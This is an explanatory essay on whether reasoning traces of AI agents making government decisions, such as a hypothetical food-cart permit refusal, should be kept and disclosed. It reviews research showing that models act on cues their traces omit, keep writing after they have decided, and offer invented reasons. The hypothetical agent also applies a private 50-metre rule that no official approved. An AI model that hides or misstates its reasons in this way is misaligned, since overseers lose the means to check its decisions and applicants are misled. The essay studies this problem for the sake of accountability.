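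Ping doubts that chain-of-thought is good enough yet. Models can start with sound reasoning and abandon it at the last moment, or struggle to choose between several valid lines of reasoning. Writing out steps can also make a model more confident at each one, which hides some of the usual signs that it has made something up. Officials who already trust computers too much may then accept a plausible explanation that has little to do with the decision.

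Much of Ping's discussion concerns an older technique, in which a user prompts an ordinary chatbot to think step by step. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so some of those findings may be out of date. The point about matching the real process still applies, but it sets a demanding standard that courts don't usually apply to people. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that judges should not probe the mental processes behind an official's decision. If an official refuses a permit on a hunch and then writes a letter giving sensible reasons, the refusal will normally stand.

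### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, thinks courts should spend less effort on the AI's explanations and more on whether the agency tested the system. If an agency has to explain each AI decision in terms a judge can follow, he argues, it will produce good stories that may not reflect what drove the result. He proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system that an agency relies on in making rules or deciding cases. It would cover:

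- what the system does, and whether a person reviews its decisions
- its training data and the data it processes in use
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people
- attempts to make it fail, and what the agency did about the results
- how the agency will monitor it
- what anyone can reconstruct about the reasoning behind individual decisions, and the known limits of those explanations
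- a log of changes to the system
- which officials are responsible for it
- restrictions imposed by the vendor, such as trade secrets

The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file a court examines when it reviews a decision, and would be subject to the same duties of preservation and disclosure. If the agency had met a set auditing standard, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

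This would help with several of the problems on Mill Lane. An agency whose vendor withholds the raw trace would have to say so and explain why. The stored notes are data that the agent processes in use, so the dossier ought to mention them. Caputo also wants agencies to give notice when a change to a system substantially alters its results. He is mostly thinking of new or retrained models, but a single line in the agent's notes could raise the number of refusals just as much. The requirement would cover the 50-metre rule only if agencies treated changes to the agent's memory as changes to the system.

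The dossier also takes less work than examining every decision, because an agency can reuse one evaluation across thousands of cases. But it describes the system and might contain nothing about a particular applicant. An audit could find that the agent decides 98% of permits correctly, and the man with the cart could be in the other 2%. He is allowed to point to a specific flaw, but to do that he has to know that the 50-metre rule exists. The dossier would record what kind of explanation the system produces, but he would need the trace itself, or a copy of the notes, to find the rule.

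Caputo's own safeguard against invented explanations also depends on keeping material from individual cases. He suggests checking an explanation's citations against the record and testing its claims about what mattered by seeing how the system behaves in similar cases. An agency can't do either if it has deleted the explanation.

### Is the trace the agency's reasons?

*Chenery* requires an agency to defend a decision on the grounds it gave when making it, but does not settle whether a model's working text counts as those grounds. No official adopted the trace, and it may contain ideas that the model generated and then discarded. Similarly, when a judge's clerk writes a memo before a ruling, an appeal court reviews the ruling, not the memo. Caputo is more sceptical, writing that the reasons for a frontier model's decision exist, "if anywhere", in patterns of activity inside the network that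 people can't yet interpret.

The counterargument is that the agency let the model decide. If the letter is two words long and no official considered the case, the trace may be the only reasoning produced at the time. Treating it only as background would let an agency escape responsibility for bad reasoning by keeping its letters short.

An agency might withhold the trace from a requester as deliberative, then produce it in court to supplement a refusal letter that explained little. The model wrote the trace before the refusal, so it isn't an after-the-fact justification in the obvious sense. The Supreme Court has also allowed judges to uphold a poorly explained decision if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached it. But an agency that relied on the trace would have to defend the 50-metre rule, which no official approved and no applicant could have known about.

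It seems better to treat the letter, or any other explanation a responsible official adopted at the time, as the agency's reasons. The trace would be evidence of whether those reasons were the real ones. A passing remark about an untidy form would not become a ground for refusal just because the model wrote it down, and the applicant could still use the trace to challenge the letter. If the letter explains nothing, the court could send the case back and require an official to give proper reasons, which is the usual result under *Chenery*.

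Courts sometimes reject a stated reason because other evidence contradicts it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. A trace could provide similar evidence against an agency that cites a bylaw in its letter when its AI agent worked from a private rule. The agency would probably reply that a model's text doesn't prove why the model acted, and the judge would have to decide how much weight to give that objection.

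## Does a trace show why the agent acted?

Considerable experimental evidence supports the agency's objection. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that a model can act on information that its reasoning trace never mentions. The reported frequency varies enormously with the model, the kind of information and the method of counting, and researchers disagree about whether such an omission makes a trace unfaithful. For the man on Mill Lane, a trace that discusses the 50-metre rule would be fairly good evidence that the rule influenced the agent, but its absence from the trace would show very little.

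### The hint test

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one experiment:

1. The researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue. Nothing else has changed, so the cue presumably caused the switch.
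4. The researcher checks whether the trace from the second run mentions the cue. The share of traces that do is the faithfulness rate.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions. The model switches to the professor's answer in 30 of them, and 12 of those 30 traces mention the professor. The faithfulness rate is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. The researcher leaves out the other 70 questions because nobody would expect a trace to mention a cue that didn't change the answer.

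Which rate matters depends on who is asking. An auditor who wants to know how many of a city's decisions have an unmentioned cause would use the 18 silent switches in 100 questions. An applicant who already suspects such a cause in his own case should use the 18 in 30.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in the order of the options could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer depended heavily on the task. Chen and colleagues ran the hint test on two reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

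### How often models mention the cue

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of cue, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes this to more explicit cues, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

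How often models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on the kind of cue. The rate was 79.4% when the cue was presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion. It was lowest, at 35.5%, when the cue was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Of the six cues, this one is the closest to the licensing agent's stored notes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b acknowledged it 16.7% of the time, compared with 84.9% across all the cues.

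These numbers also depend on how the researcher counts. Young scored the same traces in two ways. The first was to search for telltale phrases such as "professor believes" and send the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The second, which produced the rates above, was to ask Claude Sonnet 4 whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the first method gave 97.3% and the second 53.9%. Evidently most of the traces mentioned the professor, but Claude did not classify many of them as relying on the professor's view. A journalist who searches a thousand traces for "50 metres" is using something like the first method, but an applicant who wants to show that the rule led to his refusal needs the second.

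Another of Young's comparisons gives a good reason to keep traces despite their limits. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is very large. The letter to the man on Mill Lane is a final answer, so the trace behind it could be much more informative than the letter, even if traces sometimes omit the real reason.

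In Young's test the cue arrives with the question, but an AI agent is more likely to come across such information in a file or a database. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's leanings either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

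The researchers then took the answers that followed the user's leanings and counted how many of the traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference.

The Mill Lane agent reads its notes through a tool call. The trace has a reasonable chance of mentioning a rule against hot food near schools if the notes state it, but probably a lower chance if the agent infers the rule from past results such as "Mill Lane refused, school". Citing a rule may be easier for a model than recording that it is flattering a user, so the study's results might not apply exactly to this agent. Telling the agent to name its sources doesn't look like a dependable fix. In the study, such an instruction narrowed the gap for only seven of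 the 15 models, and for Qwen 3.5 it did so mostly by making the traces worse when the evidence was in the user's message.

The study also complicates OpenAI's finding that readers do better with a trace than without one. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to judge whether a model had followed the user's leanings, and the trace gave it a detectable advantage only when the evidence had been in the user's message. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, benefited whether or not the evidence was there.

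### Writing that continues after the decision

A trace can include every relevant fact and still mislead readers about when the model decided. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They interrupted each model partway through its trace and made it answer immediately. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the answer the model would eventually give. For comparison, they had another model read the trace up to the same point and judge whether the trace had reached a conclusion.

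On easier exam questions, the probes could often predict the final answer from near the beginning of the trace, well before the other model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved as the trace went on, so the written steps seem to have helped produce the answer. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probes and the text-reading model improved, where zero would mean that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap shrank less on hard questions than it did for DeepSeek-R1.

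Some of the reasoning in the traces was genuine, however. Backtracking and statements of sudden realisation appeared almost entirely in responses where the probes also detected large changes in the model's expected answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed nine open models step by step through seven sets of problems. They used the probability that a model's internal activity gave to the correct answer to estimate, imperfectly, when the model had settled on an answer. The estimate and the written text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were steps that the model wrote after its answer had apparently settled. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers.

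According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), models typically commit to an answer after a single pivotal step. Knowing which step that was would be very useful to an investigator, but it is hard to tell from the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each point in a trace and measured how much every step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences in the same trace each suggested that the model might have made a mistake, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

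Only about 2% of the steps in the main test were important in this way. The researchers asked other models to find these steps by reading the trace. The best model did better than chance but got only a ninth of the achievable score. Models trained for the task did reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but still did poorly when it was right.

Du and colleagues also had a small model judge 100 accounts of people's behaviour, with and without a cue. At least one step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of the traces without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. When the cue was present, the model gave the cue's answer 95% of the time. A trace can therefore mention a cue in a sentence that has no effect, because the cue has already determined the answer. If the note about schools determined the agent's decision in the Mill Lane case as soon as the agent read it, much of the two-page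 trace might have made no difference either.

### Faulty traces and the choice of cases

Even a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to also test for validity, or whether the steps correctly lead from the facts to the answer. Validity is hard to check in ordinary prose. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems that software can check line by line.

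When the problems were no harder than those in training, which required at most 15 operations, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which required 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) had invalid traces. Just over half of the faulty traces contained no error that a reader could find without the original problem, because the arithmetic was right but a step used the wrong quantity. The equivalent on Mill Lane would be a correct calculation of the distance to the wrong school, which a reader would need the logged map results to notice. The study didn't test large commercial models, which may make such mistakes much less often.

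The choice of cases can also distort a faithfulness score. Some researchers measure faithfulness only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculated how much this matters. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and treated it as a sign of faithfulness if the model's answer changed to the new correct result.

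GLM-5.3 passed this check on 50.7% of 1,000 problems. Among only the problems it had originally answered correctly, which were 51.5% of the total, it passed on 58.1%. That implies a pass rate of about 43% on the rest. The difference between the two published scores is

Δ = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

where *A* is 1 if the model passes the check and 0 if it fails, and *C* is 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The covariance in the numerator measures how far the two go together. If they are unrelated, or if every original answer is correct, selecting correct answers does no harm. All four of the models that sometimes answered wrongly got higher scores when Pan and Pan counted only correct answers, though the difference was statistically significant for just two of them individually. Part of the explanation is that correct answers tend to come from easier problems.

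An agency could make the same mistake by testing its agent's traces only on refusals that survived an appeal. It would probably overestimate how reliable the traces are.

### Can a trace be faithful if it omits the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers have read too much into the hint test. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so a trace of a few paragraphs must leave some of it out. In their view, a trace that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete without being false, and researchers who call it unfaithful confuse incompleteness with falsehood.

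They first reproduced the familiar result. With three small models and three kinds of cue, at least 80% of the traces from switched answers did not mention the cue. They then examined those traces in other ways.

In one test, researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% in one of them. In another test, researchers made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the three models, at least half the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

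Next they asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more attempts. They generated 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would contain a mention. If *c* of the *n* traces that followed the cue mention it, this chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor's opinion, one model came close to 90% at 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the cue was in the question's metadata, or was a pattern of black squares beside the answers, extra attempts barely helped these models. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many of the omissions in the professor case come from compression, and that the others may be real unfaithfulness.

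The 90% figure is less reassuring for the man on Mill Lane than it looks, because the city has only one trace from the actual refusal. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent attempts would still produce at least one mention 89% of the time.

Their last test, the most persuasive, separates a cue's direct influence from its influence through the trace. Suppose the licensing agent has a 20% chance of refusing a cart when the note about schools is missing. An investigator adds the note but makes the agent use the trace it wrote without the note, and the chance rises to 45%. The direct effect is 25 percentage points. The investigator then removes the note and gives the agent the trace it wrote with the note present, which never mentions the note. If the chance of refusal is now 50%, the note's indirect effect through the trace is 30 points.

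When the cue was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models, which means that traces that didn't mention the cue were still helping to produce the answers. The results were less consistent in larger models, and in one of them, Qwen-3-32B, one kind of cue had a negative indirect effect. The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable, though the results of the first two tests held when the researchers excluded every trace that contained words from the cue. They claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove a trace is unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

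This is a good reason to think traces are useful for studying models, but it helps a records requester much less. A trace that reflects the influence of the 50-metre rule without naming it may count as faithful, but the man still wouldn't learn from it that the rule exists.

A second defence of traces is that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Scott Emmons et al. and Sydney Von Arx et al. that indicates this. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that how much a model relies on its trace depends more on its training and the difficulty of the problem than on its size. The hint test is close to a worst case for faithfulness, because a model doesn't need written steps to copy a suggested answer.

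An agent probably needs to write down what it has found when it investigates a complicated benefits claim over 30 tool calls, but probably not when it refuses a food cart permit because of a single rule. Traces may therefore be least reliable in simple, repetitive cases, which are presumably the ones agencies will give to agents first.

### Omission, invention and other failures

A trace can mislead its reader in several ways, and the experiments don't always separate them. On Mill Lane they might look like this:

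- Omission: the agent applies the 50-metre rule, but the trace doesn't mention it.
- Invention: the trace gives a reason that played no part, say, that the pavement is too narrow, or describes a check that the agent never made.
- Reasoning after the fact: the agent settles on a refusal when it reads the note, then writes another page weighing the fines and the map as though the case were still open.
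- Unreadable text: the trace contains words or symbols that help the model but that a person can't follow.

Unreadable text sounds the most alarming but would probably mislead people the least, because a requester who received it would at least know that the city hadn't explained itself. Such text can evidently accompany good answers. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace, and their models learned to write scrambled text of their own. On the hardest problems, these models got 60.1% right, compared with 58.0% for models trained on clean traces.

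Reasoning written after the decision is more deceptive. The man might believe that his clean record on fines nearly changed the decision, when it never could have. The facts in such a trace can still be correct, and they may include the real reason.

Other material can reveal what a trace leaves out. If the event log shows that the agent opened its notes but the trace never mentions them, an investigator knows to examine the notes.

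An invented explanation would mislead a records reader most, because it seems complete and respectable and gives the reader no obvious reason to look for another. The man could spend his whole appeal measuring the pavement when he was refused for a different reason. Omission and invention presumably often occur together, since a trace that leaves out the real reason for a refusal usually has to give another.

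*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows that a plausible argument in a trace can make a problem harder to notice than silence would. It tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document, and classified their traces when they departed from it. GPT-4o typically changed the content without saying so. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. That argument may have been the model's real reason rather than an invented one. But a reader would need the original instructions to see that nobody had asked the model to judge the source. A city that keeps its agent's traces should therefore keep the standing instructions with them.

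### What the Mill Lane trace could prove

The trace would prove that the model produced certain words during the run, before it sent the letter. If those words include the 50-metre rule, the city would struggle to claim that the rule had nothing to do with the case. For most other claims, an investigator can use the trace to decide where to look, but other evidence is better.

| Claim | What the trace contributes | Better evidence |
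|---|---|---|
| The agent opened its notes | A mention, which could be wrong | Event log |
| The notes contained a 50-metre rule | A quotation or paraphrase | Saved copy of the notes |
| The map put the cart 40 metres from a school | The agent's reading of the result | Logged result of the query |
| The rule makes refusals more likely | A reason to suspect it | Reruns with and without the note |
| The rule caused this refusal | A strong suggestion, if the reasoning relies on the rule | None that is conclusive; the trace, log and reruns together |
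| The man's surname made no difference | Almost nothing | Reruns with a different surname |

A trace is easiest to misuse in the case described in the last row. A city accused of discrimination might point out that the trace never mentions the man's name or nationality. Given the results of the hint tests, that omission should carry very little weight. An investigator could change the surname on the form, leave everything else alone, and compare the refusal rates. This requires the original inputs but not the original trace.

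Event logs also have limits. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, recommends recording which tool an agent chose, what it sent to the tool, what came back, and how the result affected later steps. Software can easily log the first three but can't directly observe the fourth. An agent might look up the fines register and refuse the permit regardless of what it found. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), some agents still acted when researchers withheld the decisive evidence, and they responded more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence.

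Investigators who rerun an agent with changed facts should also make it reason from scratch. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write a trace from one version of a passage, then replaced the passage with a version that supported a different answer. When the models continued from the old trace, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of cases. When they started their reasoning from scratch, they followed the new evidence in most cases. If an investigator changes the distance to the school from 40 metres to 400 but leaves the agent's original reasoning in place, the agent might well refuse again, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the distance didn't matter.

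Even careful reruns show only that the rule matters in general. A trace that contains reasoning about the rule followed by a refusal connects the rule to that particular run, which is perhaps the best use of a trace in an individual case.

### Comparison with an official's memo

People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. This is very close to the hint test. A licensing officer who dislikes food carts could also write a sincere memo about pedestrian safety. Archives keep such memos without asking whether they are faithful, so it would be odd to throw away traces for the same fault. Courts reviewing a decision under *Chenery* also start from the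 reasons the agency gave.

In some respects a trace is better evidence than a memo an official writes after the decision. The memo can't have influenced the decision, whereas a trace becomes part of the model's input as it is written and can change what the model does. An investigator can also rerun the model with one fact changed, such as whether there is a school nearby, which isn't possible with a human official.

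An official who signs a memo takes responsibility for it. A lawyer can question her about it, colleagues can contradict her, and she may lose her job if she lied. She may also remember things she didn't write down. Nobody takes that responsibility for a trace, and a model that answers questions later produces new text.

Readers also rely on their experience of how people write. If an official writes "on reflection, I was wrong about the distance" in a memo, a reader can reasonably guess that this was a turning point. The geometry example from Du and colleagues suggests that such guesses are unreliable with traces, since two similar expressions of doubt had completely different effects.

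Errors also spread differently. One officer's unspoken dislike of food carts affects the applications on her desk, but if a model tends to leave stored notes out of its traces, the same gap could appear in every city that uses it. However, testing that model in one city would also help the others, whereas studying one licensing officer would reveal little about other officers.

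## How do officials and agencies behave when their records will be read?

Officials may leave more out of a memo if they expect a journalist to read it. The best evidence on this comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993, members of the committee that sets interest rates learned that the public would eventually read what they said in meetings, and they began citing more figures and asking fewer questions. The evidence that freedom-of-information laws make officials write less is weaker, and most of the clear cases involve senior politicians or dangerous subjects. This evidence matters for AI agents because officials would still write an agent's instructions, choose the product and control its settings.

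### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Staff had taped the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards, but most did not know that the staff first typed up nearly verbatim transcripts and kept a copy. They found out in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended this policy to new meetings.

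Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, warned Congress that Fed policymakers needed to be able to test "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" in private. Otherwise, he feared, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage tested his prediction in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997, before and after the discovery. They coded whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed, and whether voting members then voted against it. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own forecasts, but their votes did not change. Since the Fed had always published the votes, this supports the idea that publication was the cause. Members also became less likely to object in discussion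 and then vote in favour.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyse what members said in two separate parts of each meeting. In the first part, members describe the economy, having prepared for weeks. In the second, they discuss policy in response to the chairman's proposal, so they have to improvise more. The main comparison covers only the 19 people who were members in October 1993, over roughly four years before and four years after that month. The table shows the change in each member's average contribution to a meeting.

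| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the policy discussion, members evidently made fewer but longer speeches and cited more data. These averages could be misleading, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed short interruptions. The economy also changed, and central bankers in general may have become more technical.

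To get around this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Editing and economic news should affect both groups, but newer members have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publication. The equation is

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η*E*ᵢₜ + φ(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

where *y* might be the number of questions that member *i* asked at meeting *t*. The term α captures that member's usual habits, δ captures whatever affected everyone at that meeting, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *E* is the member's years of experience in the Fed, with η as its ordinary effect, and *T* is 1 after the discovery and 0 before. The important number is φ, which measures how much the reaction to publication varied with each extra year of experience.

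For questions about policy, φ was 0.026, so a newcomer cut back by 20 × 0.026 = 0.52 more questions per meeting than a colleague with 20 more years in the Fed. Newcomers also kept to a narrower set of policy topics and used less language associated with dissent. In the discussion of the economy, however, they covered more topics than before and cited about four more numbers per meeting, relative to the same experienced colleague. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as better preparation for the economic discussion and more conformity in the policy discussion.

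They then tried to work out which effect was larger by measuring how well the topics one member raised predicted what the others talked about later. By this measure, newer members gained influence over their colleagues, including Greenspan. That suggests the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, though it doesn't show that the Fed set better interest rates.

Both findings have weaknesses. When Hansen and colleagues put the earlier coding of spoken dissent into their own equation, the difference between newer and older members was not statistically significant. When they ran a check that set the discovery in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion seemed to rise about as much as after the real event, although the estimate was too noisy to count as an effect. A member who quotes more figures may also simply want to look well prepared.

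Some of the argument may also have moved into private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the Fed's Washington-based governors one by one in the week before a meeting, and no transcript covers those conversations. These visits probably don't explain the results, which got stronger when Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors and looked only at the chairman and the regional bank presidents.

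The Bank of England later tried to encourage members of its rate-setting committee to prepare for meetings without also encouraging them to conform. Members debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

### Do access laws make officials write less?

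The Fed's members could change what they said but could not stop the recording. Most officials can choose whether to write something down, and critics of freedom-of-information laws say that they increasingly don't. In the UK this is called the chilling effect, and several former prime ministers have complained about it. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Freedom of Information Act, said the Act made people cautious about recording frank conversations.

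The Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London, looked for a chilling effect in about 120 interviews. *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell 211015* (2015), the official record of a meeting with the head of a commission reviewing the Act, summarises the findings. It lists three things people mean by a chilling effect: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and a poorer official record. Ministers strongly believed in the effect, while officials had more balanced views and knew that few pieces of advice would ever be requested. The researchers found no strong evidence that the Act directly caused a chill, and noted that tight budgets and the move to electronic files had also made records worse.

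According to *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, the Unit concluded that the quality of advice had not suffered but that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. Ministers could therefore be as well informed as before, while people who later read the archived files learn less.

Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, reports that the law, if anything, made civil servants take record-keeping more seriously, because they expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. Worthy also notes that use of the exemptions for policymaking has not jumped. The lack of a jump is rather weak evidence, because officials who write nothing down have no records to withhold.

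Worthy does see a chilling effect among senior politicians. An inquiry into a renewable heating subsidy in Northern Ireland revealed that people in government had kept no record of some meetings in order to frustrate requests. During the Covid pandemic, the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told a WhatsApp group that he was deleting its messages because they "can be captured in an FoI".

Files can reveal bad habits that officials might not admit to in interviews. After Jay Gilbert argued in *The Access to Information Act and Its Effect on Public Records Creators* that Canada's 1983 access law had changed what officials put on paper, archivists at the country's National Archives compared files from before and after the law in seven areas of government. Badgley, Dixon and Dozois report in *In Search of the Chill* that the archivists expected to find thinner files after the law, but didn't. Records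 of aircraft registration contained the same kinds of material in both periods. The files on Prime Minister Mulroney's visit to Moscow in 1993 were as detailed as those on Prime Minister Trudeau's in 1971, and sometimes there was one more file for the later visit.

The minutes of two committees got shorter. The archivists found no direct evidence that the law was responsible and attributed the change to administrative needs and the minute-takers' style. But it is hard to imagine what direct evidence there could be other than a recorded decision to write less.

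In May 1989, the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with national policy on blood products, voted unanimously to destroy the recordings and transcripts of its executive meetings so that nobody could request them. The vote came to light at a public inquiry six years later. The archivists included the case as a known scandal, but their comparison of files couldn't have found a similar one, because they compared only records that had survived and reached the archives.

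The Swedish argument is more pessimistic. Sweden has had a right of access to official documents since 1766, but in 2004 Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former head of the National Audit Office, wrote that people who came to look would find little there. In her view, the right of access had undermined itself. Waldemarson (2015), in *Openness and Elite Oral History*, cites a former civil servant who said that government offices regularly purge informal notes, especially before elections. In the review *Freedom of Information*, Moss (2009) found the Swedish chapter of a book subtitled *Open Access, Empty Archives?* compelling on the growth of an "oral decision-making culture" but thought the rest of the book hardly answered the question in its subtitle.

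These informed observers are describing what they saw and may well be right about the gaps, but the cause is less certain. Waldemarson herself notes that the Swedish government produces more documents than ever, and she lists other reasons for the gaps, such as mobile phones, a faster pace of work and more informal procedures. Sweden also has no recent period without a right of access to compare against, since that right is older than the modern civil service.

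Even very large datasets don't solve the problem. Zuijderwijk, Beerepoot and colleagues (2026), in *Shadows of Transparency*, analysed 15,277 Dutch information requests for signs of nine kinds of obstruction, but could measure only six. They could not measure "document suppression", in which an office stops producing a type of record after a request has exposed it.

Offices seem to keep routine files well because they need them, while the known evasions happened where exposure would have hurt someone. A licensing office would probably keep its agent's files for the same practical reasons that Canada kept its aircraft records. Evasion is a greater risk for an agent that works on a minister's policy, or for the Mill Lane agent once a newspaper has started asking about food carts.

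### Likely responses to a rule on traces

No government seems to have required agencies to keep and release reasoning traces, so nobody has observed a response to such a rule. Some likely responses have already occurred with older technology or chatbots, and others are guesses.

The idea that officials will write vaguer prompts is still a prediction. The prompts that reporters have obtained so far, such as those from Kingsland, were remarkably candid, presumably because the people who wrote them didn't expect others to read them. Officials now have more reason to expect it, and the Fed's experience suggests that their prompts will become longer and more formal, with fewer naive questions. Researchers could test this by comparing the logs that reporters published from Washington State cities in 2025 with later logs from the same cities, much as economists did with the Fed's transcripts.

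Officials have moved government business to private accounts before. Worthy describes Michael Gove in 2012 as the first of many UK ministers caught using private email for it. An official could just as easily ask a chatbot an awkward question on a personal phone, though this is a prediction, since none of the released logs would show it. Agents are harder to move to private accounts. The Mill Lane agent needs the city's databases and email, so an official can't run it from a private account. But she could draft its instructions with a private chatbot and paste in only the final version.

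The US National Archives has noted that the audit trail is easy to switch off in some products. Officials have deleted messages and tapes to avoid public records requests, but there is no documented case of an agency disabling an AI log for that reason. The motive would be hard to prove, because privacy and storage costs are also legitimate reasons to keep fewer records.

There is better evidence that companies see a market for products that store little. Axon sells Draft One, which turns audio from police body cameras into draft reports and doesn't keep the original draft. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes an Axon product manager who said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers. Without the original, nobody can later check which words came from the AI and which from the officer. The remark shows what Axon thinks its customers want, but it's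 still a guess whether any police force chose the product for that reason.

There is only partial evidence of nominal human review. In the Kentucky decision, Louisville's review policy helped it withhold chatbot outputs. It is still a prediction that other agencies will adopt such policies mainly to get the exemption, and that their officials will approve an agent's letters without reading them.

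A rule might also make officials more careful, as publication apparently did at the Fed. If a licensing manager knew that an applicant could obtain the agent's notes, she would have good reason to read them first. She might then find the 50-metre rule in January, before the agent refuses anybody, and either delete it or ask the council to adopt it properly. This too is a prediction, but reading the notes would take her little effort and would protect her from embarrassment.

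### An agent that writes by default

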